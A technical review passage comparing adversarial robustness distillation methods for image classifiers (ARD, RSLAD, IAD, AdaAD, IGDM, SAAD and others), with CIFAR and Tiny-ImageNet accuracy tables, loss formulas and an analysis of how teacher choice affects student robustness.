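Zi and colleagues' teacher for CIFAR-10 was the released TRADES WideResNet-34-10, which has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows results for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
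|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 83.20% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

RSLAD's ResNet-18 comes within 1.6 points of a teacher with four times as many weights. Zi and colleagues argue that robustness rises steadily from no distillation, to self-distillation in TRADES, to distillation from a stronger teacher. The ResNet-18 results only partly support this, because ARD and TRADES perform equally under AutoAttack and ARD is better only in clean accuracy, by two points. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD beats ARD by 1.1 points with ResNet-18 and by 0.6 with MobileNetV2.

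The RSLAD students trained for 300 epochs, compared with 200 for ARD and 100 for TRADES. Training the other methods for 300 epochs raised TRADES to 49.50% and ARD to 49.70% on ResNet-18, so RSLAD's lead over both was still about 1.8 points. The lead was wider at the last checkpoint, where TRADES had fallen to 47.59% and ARD to 48.72%, while RSLAD, which hardly overfits with this teacher, still had 51.32%.

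An ablation on ResNet-18 replaced ARD's attack and training loss with RSLAD's, first one at a time and then together. All four runs lasted 300 epochs.

| Training loss | Attack | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 54.49% | 49.70% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.70% | 54.84% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.44% | 55.01% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% |

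Under AutoAttack, the new attack alone adds 0.65 points and the new loss alone adds 0.24, but together they add 1.79. Under PGD, the loss helps more than the attack. These are small differences between single runs, so the table supports using both changes together but does not establish which one helps more.

The comparison with ARD also does not isolate the effect of removing the true label from the training loss. Zi and colleagues say that they kept ARD's original settings, which on CIFAR-10 use α = 1 and therefore include no label loss. If so, the change of loss added a clean distillation term and lowered the temperature from 30 to 1. Goldblum and colleagues had tried a clean distillation term and an attack on the KL divergence in ARD, and rejected both. The clean term sharply reduced robust accuracy, and the attack reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness. They used a MobileNetV2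 student and a higher temperature, which may explain the disagreement, but these experiments do not test that directly.

The source of the soft labels had a much larger effect. Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD on ResNet-18 with two substitutes for the robust teacher.

| Soft labels | Clean | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
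| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Label smoothing softens the target without adding information about which classes resemble each other. It does better than an ordinary teacher at both checkpoints but is seven points behind a robust teacher by the end of training, so soft targets alone do not explain RSLAD's results.

Zi and colleagues also repeated Goldblum's comparison of targets from x and x′. Using the teacher's prediction on x′ everywhere reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.49% to 49.79%. Most of this loss came from changing the target in the attack, since accuracy was 51.26% when the attack kept the target from x and only the adversarial term in the weight update used x′.

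The teacher does not have to be larger than the student. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 49.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a second ResNet-18 distilled from it had 50.75%. TRADES trained for 300 epochs reached only 49.50%, so longer training explains little of the gain. This is the most direct comparison of self-distillation with distillation from a frozen network, since the architecture is the same and the teacher was trained with TRADES. It suggests that a fixed, already robust target is useful in itself, although the two methods also differ in their clean loss.

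In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 15 teachers from RobustBench and a ResNet-18 student. RSLAD had higher AutoAttack accuracy than ARD with every teacher, by 2.4 points on average, which is stronger evidence than the original single comparison. RSLAD exceeded the TRADES baseline of 46.46% with 11 of the 15 teachers, and ARD with only four, so distilling from a robust teacher does not reliably improve on TRADES. Zi and colleagues had already noticed that their student stopped improving once the teacher was larger than a WideResNet-34-10.

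RSLAD also does not protect the student from the teacher's errors. If the teacher gives a training image of a cat the prediction (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), with cat as class 1, both terms of the loss train the student to predict class 2. ARD uses the same target on x′, but its label loss can counteract the error when α is below 1. Later methods correct such targets or give them less weight.

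## Correcting and choosing the teacher's targets, 2020 to 2025

ARD and RSLAD both use the teacher's prediction on the clean image x as the student's target on x′. If the teacher misclassifies x, the student learns the mistake. Even if the teacher is right about x, the target can be poor because x′ looks slightly different and should have slightly different probabilities, which was Pang's objection to fixed labels. Giving x′ to the teacher instead may also produce a poor target, because a robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, while the inner attack builds x′ against the student.

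### Weighting by the teacher's reliability

Zhu and colleagues measured this risk on CIFAR-10. As the student trained, the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial images kept falling. They attributed this to the student's growing robustness, which leads to harder adversarial images of a kind the teacher was not trained on. They also grouped the training images by whether the teacher was right on x and x′. During training, the group it got right on both shrank, the group it got right only on x grew, and the group it got wrong on both stayed the same size. They argued that the teacher could not be wrong on x but right on x′, because an attack only makes a wrong prediction worse. That does not strictly follow, since the attack raises the student's loss and could move the teacher's prediction either way.

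Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), adds a second target, the student's own clean prediction. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the version built on ARD minimises

loss = KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) ) + γ · KL( student(x) ‖ student(x′) )

The second term is the TRADES penalty, weighted by γ = 1 − q^0.1, where q is the teacher's probability for the true class on the attacked image x′. The weight therefore grows as the teacher does worse on x′. On CIFAR-10, γ is zero for the first 60 epochs because the student's predictions are still unreliable.

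Zhu and colleagues describe the principle as full reliance on the teacher in the first group, partial reliance in the second and none in the third. Their loss reduces reliance on the teacher much less than this. With an exponent of 0.1, γ is 0.07 when q is 0.50, 0.21 when q is 0.10 and only 0.37 when q is 0.01. The teacher's term always keeps its full weight, so a wrong teacher prediction remains the main target even for images in the third group.

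The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack when the teacher and student are both ResNet-18s.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | ARD student | IAD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's method | 46.70% | 48.05% | 48.66% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.47% | 49.92% | 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100, Mądry's method | 21.55% | 23.34% | 23.66% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.46% | 25.36% | 25.84% |

IAD gains between 0.25 and 0.6 points of robust accuracy over ARD and loses between 0.6 and 1.1 points of clean accuracy. But when Lee and Chung tested 15 RobustBench teachers with a ResNet-18 student, IAD beat ARD with only five of them, and its average was marginally lower.

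Strong teachers may make too few mistakes for the correction to matter. Lee and Chung tested two of their teachers on the adversarial images used to train a ResNet-18 student, and the teachers classified 98.7% and 99.4% of them correctly. They also corrected the teacher's remaining errors by swapping the probabilities of its top class and the true class. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.35% to 50.07%. Zhu's teachers were far weaker, so their errors may have done more harm, but the gain was still small.

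### Mixing in the true label

Adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), the method of Maroto and colleagues, gives x′ to both networks and mixes the teacher's prediction with the true label:

loss = CE( student(x′), α · teacher(x′) + (1 − α) · y )

Suppose class 1 is correct and the teacher predicts (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) on x′. With α = 0.5, the target becomes (0.65, 0.30, 0.05), which favours the correct class. Any α below 0.77 corrects this error. An α below 0.5 corrects every possible error, but also weakens the teacher's information about the other classes. Maroto and colleagues found that with a robust teacher, robust accuracy was highest at a high α, so only a little of the label was useful. Mixing in the label helped more with an ordinary teacher, whose predictions on x′ can be badly distorted by an attack.

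The teacher and student were the same size because the aim was to improve robust networks, not only to compress them. All the networks in the next table are ResNet-18s. The single-step teacher was trained with a fast variant of the fast gradient sign method, and the PGD teachers were trained with seven steps.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
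|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22% | 46.99% | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary | 86.28% | 44.63% | 62.09% | 19.56% |
| Single-step | 83.80% | 47.05% | 58.38% | 23.44% |
| PGD | 82.70% | 47.66% | 56.87% | 24.61% |
| Average of four PGD teachers | 82.96% | 47.96% | 58.34% | 24.93% |

The PGD teacher adds 4.9 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 0.7 on CIFAR-10. Maroto and colleagues attribute the difference to the many similar classes in CIFAR-100, for which soft labels provide more information. The ordinary teacher raises clean accuracy on both datasets. The difference between the two teachers' effects comes partly from tuning, because the researchers chose α and the teacher's stopping point to maximise clean accuracy for ordinary teachers and robust accuracy for the others.

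Student robustness peaked when the teacher's adversarial training stopped at about epoch 30 of 50, although the student's clean accuracy was then lower. As with distillation on clean images, overtrained teachers probably become too confident to provide good soft labels.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

AKD uses the teacher's prediction on x′ as a target but still chooses x′ by attacking the student's loss on the true label. In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put the teacher into the attack as well. Their method, AdaAD, looks for the permitted input on which the two networks disagree most, then reduces that disagreement:

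minimise the average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of KL( teacher(x′) ‖ student(x′) ) ]

(The student comes first in the paper's notation, while the teacher comes first in Lee and Chung's.) Ideally the student would match the teacher at every point of the permitted region. Averaging their disagreement over so many dimensions is infeasible, but the average cannot exceed the maximum, so lowering the maximum lowers an upper bound on the average.

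The objective has the same form as Pang's self-consistent robust error. The teacher supplies the estimate of t(x′) and the gradient that Pang and colleagues lacked. Huang and colleagues apply Pang's argument about excessive smoothness to RSLAD, whose target stays constant across the region.

This example compares the objectives of three attacks. The teacher predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) on x, class 1 is correct, and each attack selects from the same two candidate images.

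| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's prediction | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) |
| Teacher's prediction | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Cross-entropy with the label (ARD) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| KL(teacher(x)‖student(x′)) (RSLAD) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| KL(teacher(x′)‖student(x′)) (AdaAD) | 0.005 | 0.10 |

When the student misclassifies one perturbed image and classifies another correctly but with too little confidence, ARD and RSLAD choose the first. AdaAD chooses the second if the teacher is almost as uncertain as the student about the first. Huang and colleagues point out that the images AdaAD finds need not be adversarial. They argue that the attack can therefore search a larger region than ε without making the task impossible for a small student. Their best ResNet-18 reached 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

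Goldblum and colleagues had found that targets computed from x′ made ARD worse, and the choice of attack may explain why AdaAD succeeds with them. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, kept AdaAD's loss but replaced its attack with ordinary PGD on the student. With a CIFAR-100 teacher from *Better Diffusion Models*, the student's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 28.06% to 25.62%, below the 26.76% that RSLAD reached with the same teacher and 50% more epochs. The three methods ranked in the same order with two other teachers. A target that moves with x′ therefore seems to help mainly when the attack maximises the student's disagreement with it. Zi's result is harder to explain this way, since RSLAD also lost accuracy when both the attack and the loss used the teacher's prediction on x′.

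AdaAD is slow and memory-intensive because its attack follows the teacher's gradient, which requires a backward pass through the larger network at every step. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, using the ordinary attack instead reduced the time per epoch from 10.6 minutes to 2.3 and more than halved memory use.

AdaAD does not correct for a teacher that is wrong at x′. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a version combined with IAD, but in Lee's tests on CIFAR-10 it reached 52.88%, compared with 52.79% for plain AdaAD.

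### Matching how the teacher's output changes

Two networks can give the same prediction at x′ and still respond differently to further changes in the pixels. Lee and colleagues' module, IGDM, adds a term that compares these responses and works with any of the earlier methods.

Write f(x) for a network's logits and J for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ,

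f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

so that

f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ≈ 2Jδ

IGDM computes this difference for the teacher and the student, with δ taken from the inner attack, and penalises the discrepancy:

loss = distillation loss + α · D( teacher(x + δ) − teacher(x − δ), student(x + δ) − student(x − δ) )

In this formula, teacher and student stand for the networks' logits. Lee and colleagues used the KL divergence for D, but absolute and squared differences gave nearly the same results. Each step compares the two networks along only one direction, δ. This direction changes throughout training, and because the attack follows gradients, the output tends to change a lot along it.

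The approximation requires a network that is nearly linear around each image, as robust networks are. Lee and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and found that the linear formula missed between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output for three robust teachers. For a student, this share kept growing under ordinary training but stayed small under adversarial training and ARD. Subtracting the output at x − δ also cancels the second-order term, so the difference is more accurate than either approximation alone.

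Matching the student's input gradients to the teacher's extends their agreement at x to nearby points. To first order, the distance between the two networks' outputs at x + δ is at most their distance at x plus the length of (J_teacher − J_student)δ, where J is a network's input gradient. An ordinary distillation loss reduces the first term, and IGDM reduces the second.

Lee and colleagues tried two simpler substitutes for IGDM, starting from ARD on CIFAR-100 with the *Better Diffusion Models* teacher. The table gives the weight with the highest AutoAttack accuracy for each substitute, and the reported run for IGDM.

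| Added term | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 24.77% |
| Direct comparison of the input gradients | 61.05% | 25.33% |
| TRADES penalty on the student | 50.87% | 26.30% |
| IGDM | 61.62% | 28.79% |

Computing both gradients and comparing them pixel by pixel barely helped, and large weights prevented training from converging properly. The TRADES penalty, which discourages any change in the student's output, raised robustness by 1.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by over ten, whereas IGDM raised robustness by four points without lowering clean accuracy. A plain consistency penalty therefore discards useful information about how the teacher's output changes. Lee and colleagues also added the IGDM term to Mądry's method, which takes no soft labels from a teacher. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 18.86% to 29.16%, higher than AdaAD reached with the same teacher.

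The IGDM paper chose α by grid search, separately for each method, dataset and teacher, and left the other methods at their published settings. This favours IGDM, but probably not by much in these experiments. On CIFAR-100, adding IGDM to ARD gave between 27.85% and 28.79% for every α from 20 to 300.

### The methods with one teacher

The table lists what each method requires. The times are from Lee and Chung, for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor. The IGDM entry is for IGDM added to AdaAD.

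| Method | Attack maximises | Target for the student on x′ | Input given to the teacher | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy with y | teacher(x) | x | 3.4 |
| IAD | Cross-entropy with y | teacher(x) and student(x) | x for the target, x′ for γ | 5.5 |
| AKD | Cross-entropy with y | teacher(x′) mixed with y | x′ | 3.4 |
| RSLAD | KL(teacher(x)‖student(x′)) | teacher(x) | x | 5.5 |
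| AdaAD | KL(teacher(x′)‖student(x′)) | teacher(x′) | x′, at every attack step | 49 |
| IGDM | As for AdaAD | teacher(x′) and the teacher's change from x − δ to x + δ | As for AdaAD, plus x − δ | 51 |

Over 200 epochs, ARD would take about 11 hours and AdaAD nearly seven days. AdaAD also needs almost six times as much memory. The ratio depends on the teacher's size. In Lee's tests with a WideResNet-28-10, an epoch of AdaAD took under 11 minutes.

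Published accuracies for these methods come from different teachers and training lengths, so most are not comparable. Lee and Chung ran all six for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 student and the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-20 with 86.03% clean accuracy and 57.71% under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 85.57% | 48.78% |
| IAD | 84.64% | 48.67% |
| AKD | 84.51% | 49.03% |
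| RSLAD | 84.12% | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | 85.10% | 52.43% |
| IGDM | 85.31% | 52.55% |

The three methods that generate adversarial examples by maximising cross-entropy with the true label score within 0.4 points of one another, whatever their targets. The three that maximise a divergence from the teacher do better. Changing the attack appears to have mattered more than correcting the target, though RSLAD also differs from ARD in its loss. The figures seem to come from the final epoch. Mądry's method scored 40.85% under the same training schedule, about five points below Zi's best checkpoint for it, so resistance to robust overfitting may explain part of the ranking.

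AdaAD beat RSLAD with all 15 teachers, by 1.5 points on average. IGDM's 0.12-point lead over AdaAD here is smaller than the usual variation between seeds, but across the 15 teachers IGDM averaged 0.4 points higher than AdaAD and never scored below it.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, Lee and colleagues reported a gain from 52.79% to 54.02% for IGDM, while Lee and Chung measured a smaller one, from 53.24% to 53.45%. One possible reason is that Lee and Chung gave the IGDM term a weight of 1, while the original experiment used 5. The gain is clearer on CIFAR-100, where it was 2.3 points in the original paper and 1.7 points in Lee and Chung's runs with a different teacher.

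IGDM can also shorten training. Lee and colleagues combined it with AdaAD's loss and the faster attack on the student alone, and reached 29.34% on CIFAR-100 at 3.4 minutes per epoch, compared with 28.06% at 10.6 minutes for full AdaAD.

### A clean-trained guide

All these methods start from a finished robust teacher. An ordinary network has better clean accuracy, but as a frozen teacher it produced much less robust students in both ARD and RSLAD. Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (LBGAT), made an ordinary network useful by training it alongside the robust one. Their loss compares logits z:

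loss = ‖ z_robust(x′) − z_guide(x) ‖² + CE( guide(x), y )

The guide receives only clean images and learns from the true labels. The robust network has no label loss and learns only to match the guide. The first term updates both networks, so training also pulls the guide towards logits that the robust network can reproduce under attack. Cui argues that a clean-trained network better captures which classes are alike. It may mistake a dog for a cat, whereas an adversarially trained network may confidently mistake a dog for a truck.

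In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the guide was a ResNet-18 and the robust network was a WideResNet-34-10, so the "teacher" was the smaller of the two. The table lists robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 86.82% | 52.87% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 57.55% |
| LBGAT with a label loss on the robust network | 88.35% | 55.50% |
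| LBGAT with KL in place of squared error | 88.00% | 56.10% |

LBGAT was 3.3 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and slightly more robust. Replacing the squared error with KL lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Cui and colleagues suggest that KL only makes the two output distributions agree, while the squared error makes the robust network copy the guide's decision boundary. But identical distributions would give identical predicted classes, so the cause is more likely a difference in how training proceeds under the two losses. PGD results alone don't show how much of the gap is real, but Cui and colleagues also report a gain of 2.44 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

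### Two teachers, or a peer

MTARD, which Zhao, Yu and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the robust teacher and adds a second teacher trained on clean images. The clean-trained teacher guides the student on clean images and the robust teacher guides it on adversarial images, so the student does not have to learn to classify both kinds from a network that is good at only one.

Zhu and colleagues tested a related two-teacher method from 2021, in which both teachers receive x′ and the true label has a quarter of the weight. The table compares it with ARD on CIFAR-10, using the same robust teacher in each row and a student of the same architecture.

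| Networks and robust teacher | ARD, clean | ARD, AutoAttack | Two teachers, clean | Two teachers, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Mądry's method | 83.13% | 48.05% | 83.52% | 48.08% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.50% | 49.92% | 83.49% | 48.52% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry's method | 83.39% | 51.57% | 86.25% | 51.70% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 83.60% | 52.08% | 84.95% | 52.12% |

The second teacher raised clean accuracy in every row. It reduced robust accuracy only for the ResNet-18 with a TRADES teacher, perhaps because a small network has too little capacity to match both teachers. The WideResNets gained 1.4 to 2.9 points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. The two methods also differ in their label loss and in whether the input is x or x′, so the gains may not be due entirely to the ordinary teacher.

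PeerAiD, which Jaewon Jung, Jang and colleagues published in 2024, addresses the problem Zhu identified, that a frozen teacher has never trained on attacks aimed at the student. It replaces the frozen teacher with a peer network that trains alongside the student on the student's adversarial images, so the peer's training data change as the attacks do. The benefit should depend on how often a frozen teacher would fail on those images. Lee and Chung's two strong teachers did so less than 2% of the time on training data.

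### Softened labels

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, use an ordinary teacher for a smaller task. Their method, Low Temperature Distillation, keeps the TRADES penalty and replaces only the true label in the clean loss:

loss = CE( student(x), teacher(x) at temperature τ ) + λ · KL penalty between x and x′

The weight λ is about 6. The attack still uses the true label, and the teacher never receives an attacked image, so its lack of robustness does little harm. The teacher's role is to describe ambiguous images, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

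Ordinary networks are usually so confident on CIFAR-10 that their predictions need some softening, but too high a temperature would hide which classes are similar. Chen and Lee expect the best temperature to depend on the dataset, and suggest that predictions on ImageNet may already be soft enough.

LTD keeps the student's temperature fixed, so the logits have the same scale in training and in use. This avoids the gradient masking of defensive distillation, which changes the temperature between the two.

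A WideResNet-34-10 trained with LTD had 55.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and the best result with adversarial weight perturbation added was 58.19%. The released TRADES network of the same architecture has 53.08% under AutoAttack, but the two networks' training procedures differed, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gap. LTD networks have since become common teachers, such as the WideResNet-34-20 in Lee and Chung's six-method comparison.

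## Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distil a ResNet-18 from six teachers, ranging from another ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose with the teacher's size up to the WideResNet-34-10, then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, where a very large teacher is too complex for a small student to imitate.

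These teachers differed in training procedure as well as size. The four smaller ones were trained with TRADES, while the two largest came from another research group that used its own procedure. Either difference could explain the drop.

Lee and Chung used 15 teachers from RobustBench, several of which have the same architecture but different training methods. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of some of these teachers and of the ResNet-18 students distilled from them with RSLAD on CIFAR-10.

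| Source of teacher | Network | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 47.38% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 49.56% |
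| Chen and Lee (LTD) | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| None (TRADES) | | | 46.46% |

The most robust teacher produced a student weaker than a model trained with TRADES and no teacher. The LTD teacher, which is almost 17 points less robust, produced the best student. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student's is only about −0.2.

Size does not explain the pattern either. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers are equally large, but their students differ by 8.5 points. One of the 15 teachers was itself a ResNet-18, with 55.54% robust accuracy. Its student reached only 45.33%, despite having no capacity gap with the teacher.

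These accuracies seem to come from the last training epoch, when some of the students had overfitted badly. The student distilled from Bartoldson's network averaged 47.2% under PGD-20 at that point, 5.4 points below its best epoch, so its peak was probably near 52.6%. The LTD student lost only 0.15 points, so early stopping would have closed much of the gap between them.

### Overconfident soft labels

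The entropy of a prediction measures its uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability, and log 10, or about 2.30, when ten classes share it equally. Lee and Chung attacked the student on its training images and gave the altered images to the teacher. The teachers that produced weak students made predictions with very low entropy, usually with almost all the probability on the true class. The teachers that produced stronger students were less certain, though still mostly correct.

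A teacher that is almost certain of its predictions supplies soft labels that barely differ from the true labels, so distillation from it should behave like Mądry's method. With the WideResNet-28-10 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* as the teacher, ARD, IAD, AKD and RSLAD students all reached between 40.57% and 40.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.85% for Mądry's method. They also overfitted in the same way as students trained with Mądry's method.

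Lee and Chung tested whether confidence causes the overfitting by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into the predictions of a good teacher, the WideResNet-70-16 from *Fixing Data Augmentation*. Overfitting grew as the share of the true label rose. Maroto and colleagues found a similar trade-off in RSLAD, where the true label improved clean accuracy and the teacher's soft labels improved robustness.

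Mixing in the label makes the target more confident, but it also corrects the teacher's mistakes. These corrections probably don't cause the harm to the student, because in Lee and Chung's other tests, swapping the probabilities in a teacher's wrong predictions barely changed the student's accuracy.

### Adversarial variance

Lee and Chung describe the instability of these students with a quantity called adversarial variance. Suppose that many students learn from the same teacher, each on a different random sample of training images. For a test image with label y, let ŷ be one student's prediction under an attack on that student. Let ȳ be the average of these predictions, computed as a geometric mean and rescaled to add up to one. The expected loss under attack then has three parts:

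average of CE(y, ŷ) = H(y) + KL(y‖ȳ) + average of KL(ȳ‖ŷ)

The first part is the uncertainty of the label, which is zero when the label names a single class. The second, adversarial bias, is the error of the average prediction. The third, adversarial variance, is large when the students' predictions differ widely. The geometric mean is needed because it makes the average of log(ȳᵢ/ŷᵢ) the same for every class i, so the third part does not depend on the label.

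Suppose there are two classes, and one student gives the true class a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. Their losses are 0.223 and 1.609, which average 0.916. The rescaled geometric mean of their predictions is (0.5, 0.5), so the bias is 0.693 and the variance is 0.223, which add up to the same 0.916.

Lee and Chung estimated the variance by training students on two random halves of CIFAR-10, then repeating this with a new split. The estimate was 0.006 for the LTD teacher and 0.306 for the WideResNet-28-10 teacher from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Smaller training samples raised the estimates for all four teachers they tested but didn't change the teachers' ranking.

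High variance is nearly the same thing as overfitting, because students that memorise different images will disagree on new ones, so the correlation between the two is weak evidence that one causes the other. The mixed-label experiment gives stronger evidence, because it changed the targets directly and the variance rose with the share of the true label.

### Attacks that also affect the teacher

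Lee and Chung then looked at how the teacher responds to individual attacks. Let x_S be the version of an image that an attack on the student produces, and x_T the version that an attack on the teacher produces. They call the image a transferable adversarial sample if

KL( teacher(x_S) ‖ teacher(x) ) ≥ KL( teacher(x_S) ‖ teacher(x_T) )

Under the student's attack, the teacher's prediction is closer to its prediction under its own attack than to its clean prediction. Suppose the teacher predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) on the clean image and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) under its own attack. The table shows two predictions it could make under the student's attack.

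| Teacher's prediction on x_S | KL from clean prediction | KL from prediction on x_T | Transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) | 0.087 | 0.020 | Yes |
| (0.68, 0.27, 0.05) | 0.001 | 0.160 | No |

The teacher still predicts the right class in the first row, so an attack can transfer in this sense without making the teacher misclassify the input. It only has to change the teacher's probabilities.

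The next table compares four teachers. The overfitting column shows how many points of PGD-20 accuracy the student lost between its best epoch and its last.

| Teacher | Overfitting | Adversarial variance | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, WideResNet-34-10 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 68% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 5.44 | 0.083 | 20% |
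| *Generated Data*, WideResNet-28-10 | 7.01 | 0.306 | 15% |

Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the share of transferable images and the student's robust accuracy with RSLAD is about 0.90. The share predicts that accuracy far better than the teacher's own robustness does, but it cannot help someone choose a teacher in advance, because the attacks used to measure it come from a student already trained with that teacher.

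For the same reason, a low share could partly result from poor distillation rather than cause it. Changing the training method while keeping Bartoldson's network as the teacher raised the share from 20% to 33%. Lee and Chung also varied the strength of the training attack and found that the share and the student's robustness rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. But stronger training attacks generally improve robustness anyway, so this does not separate cause from effect.

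In a more direct test, a student trained for 90 epochs on all 50,000 images with Bartoldson's network as the teacher, then continued on only part of the data. At that point, 4,839 images, about a tenth, were transferable. Continuing on these alone gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.42% from the full set and above the 43.05% from the other 45,161 images. However, clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.7%.

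### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Discarding images lowers accuracy, so Lee and Chung weight them instead. Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), gives transferable images more weight. Checking directly whether an image is transferable would require an extra attack on the teacher for every image, so they looked for a measure that needs less computation.

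Write p for the teacher's prediction on x_S, q for its prediction on x_T, and m for the smallest probability in q. An image is transferable if the score

s = KL( p ‖ teacher(x) ) − KL( p ‖ q )

is at least zero. The first divergence is never negative, and the second satisfies

KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ ≤ −H(p) − log m

so that

s ≥ H(p) + log m

Higher entropy on the student's attack therefore raises a lower bound on the score. SAAD uses H(p) as the weight:

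loss = average of [ H( teacher(x_S) ) · distillation loss ]

The distillation loss is AdaAD with the IGDM term. If the teacher predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) on the attacked image, the weight is 0.75. If it predicts (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the weight is 0.06, so the image has about a twelfth of the influence.

The inequality only loosely motivates this weight. With C classes, H(p) is at most log C and m is at most 1/C, so the bound is never above zero and cannot be used to show that an image is transferable unless p and q are both uniform. Lee and Chung acknowledge that the bound can be uninformative and call the weight a heuristic. In an experiment with one teacher, a randomly chosen transferable image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

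SAAD also replaces AdaAD's slow attack. It computes the gradient of the teacher's true-class logit once, at the clean image, and uses it to estimate how that logit changes during the attack. This cuts an epoch from 51 minutes to about 12. Finally, SAAD averages the student's weights over the later part of training, a known remedy for robust overfitting.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The students are ResNet-18s, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where they are PreActResNet-18s.

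| Dataset and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, *Generated Data* WideResNet-28-10 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, LTD WideResNet-34-20 | 46.46% | 52.55% | 52.69% |
| CIFAR-100, *Better Diffusion Models* | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, *Better Diffusion Models* | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

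SAAD beats IGDM by more than five points with the two poor CIFAR-10 teachers, but the IGDM results in this table don't use weight averaging. With it, IGDM reaches 48.18% with the *Generated Data* teacher, which cuts SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2. Weight averaging, a general remedy for overfitting, therefore accounts for most of the improvement in that comparison.

The remaining gain seems to depend on how the teacher responds to the attack. When Lee and Chung used the teacher's entropy on the clean image as the weight, accuracy with the same teacher was 47.85%, slightly lower than with IGDM and averaging. Giving more weight to uncertain predictions also adds little noise. For the two teachers they checked, over 94% of predictions were correct even on the 20% of attacked images with the highest entropy.

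With the good LTD teacher, SAAD gains only 0.14 points. Plain IGDM with this teacher is two points better than SAAD with either poor teacher, so choosing a good teacher helps more than SAAD's weighting, which is more useful when the teacher is fixed.

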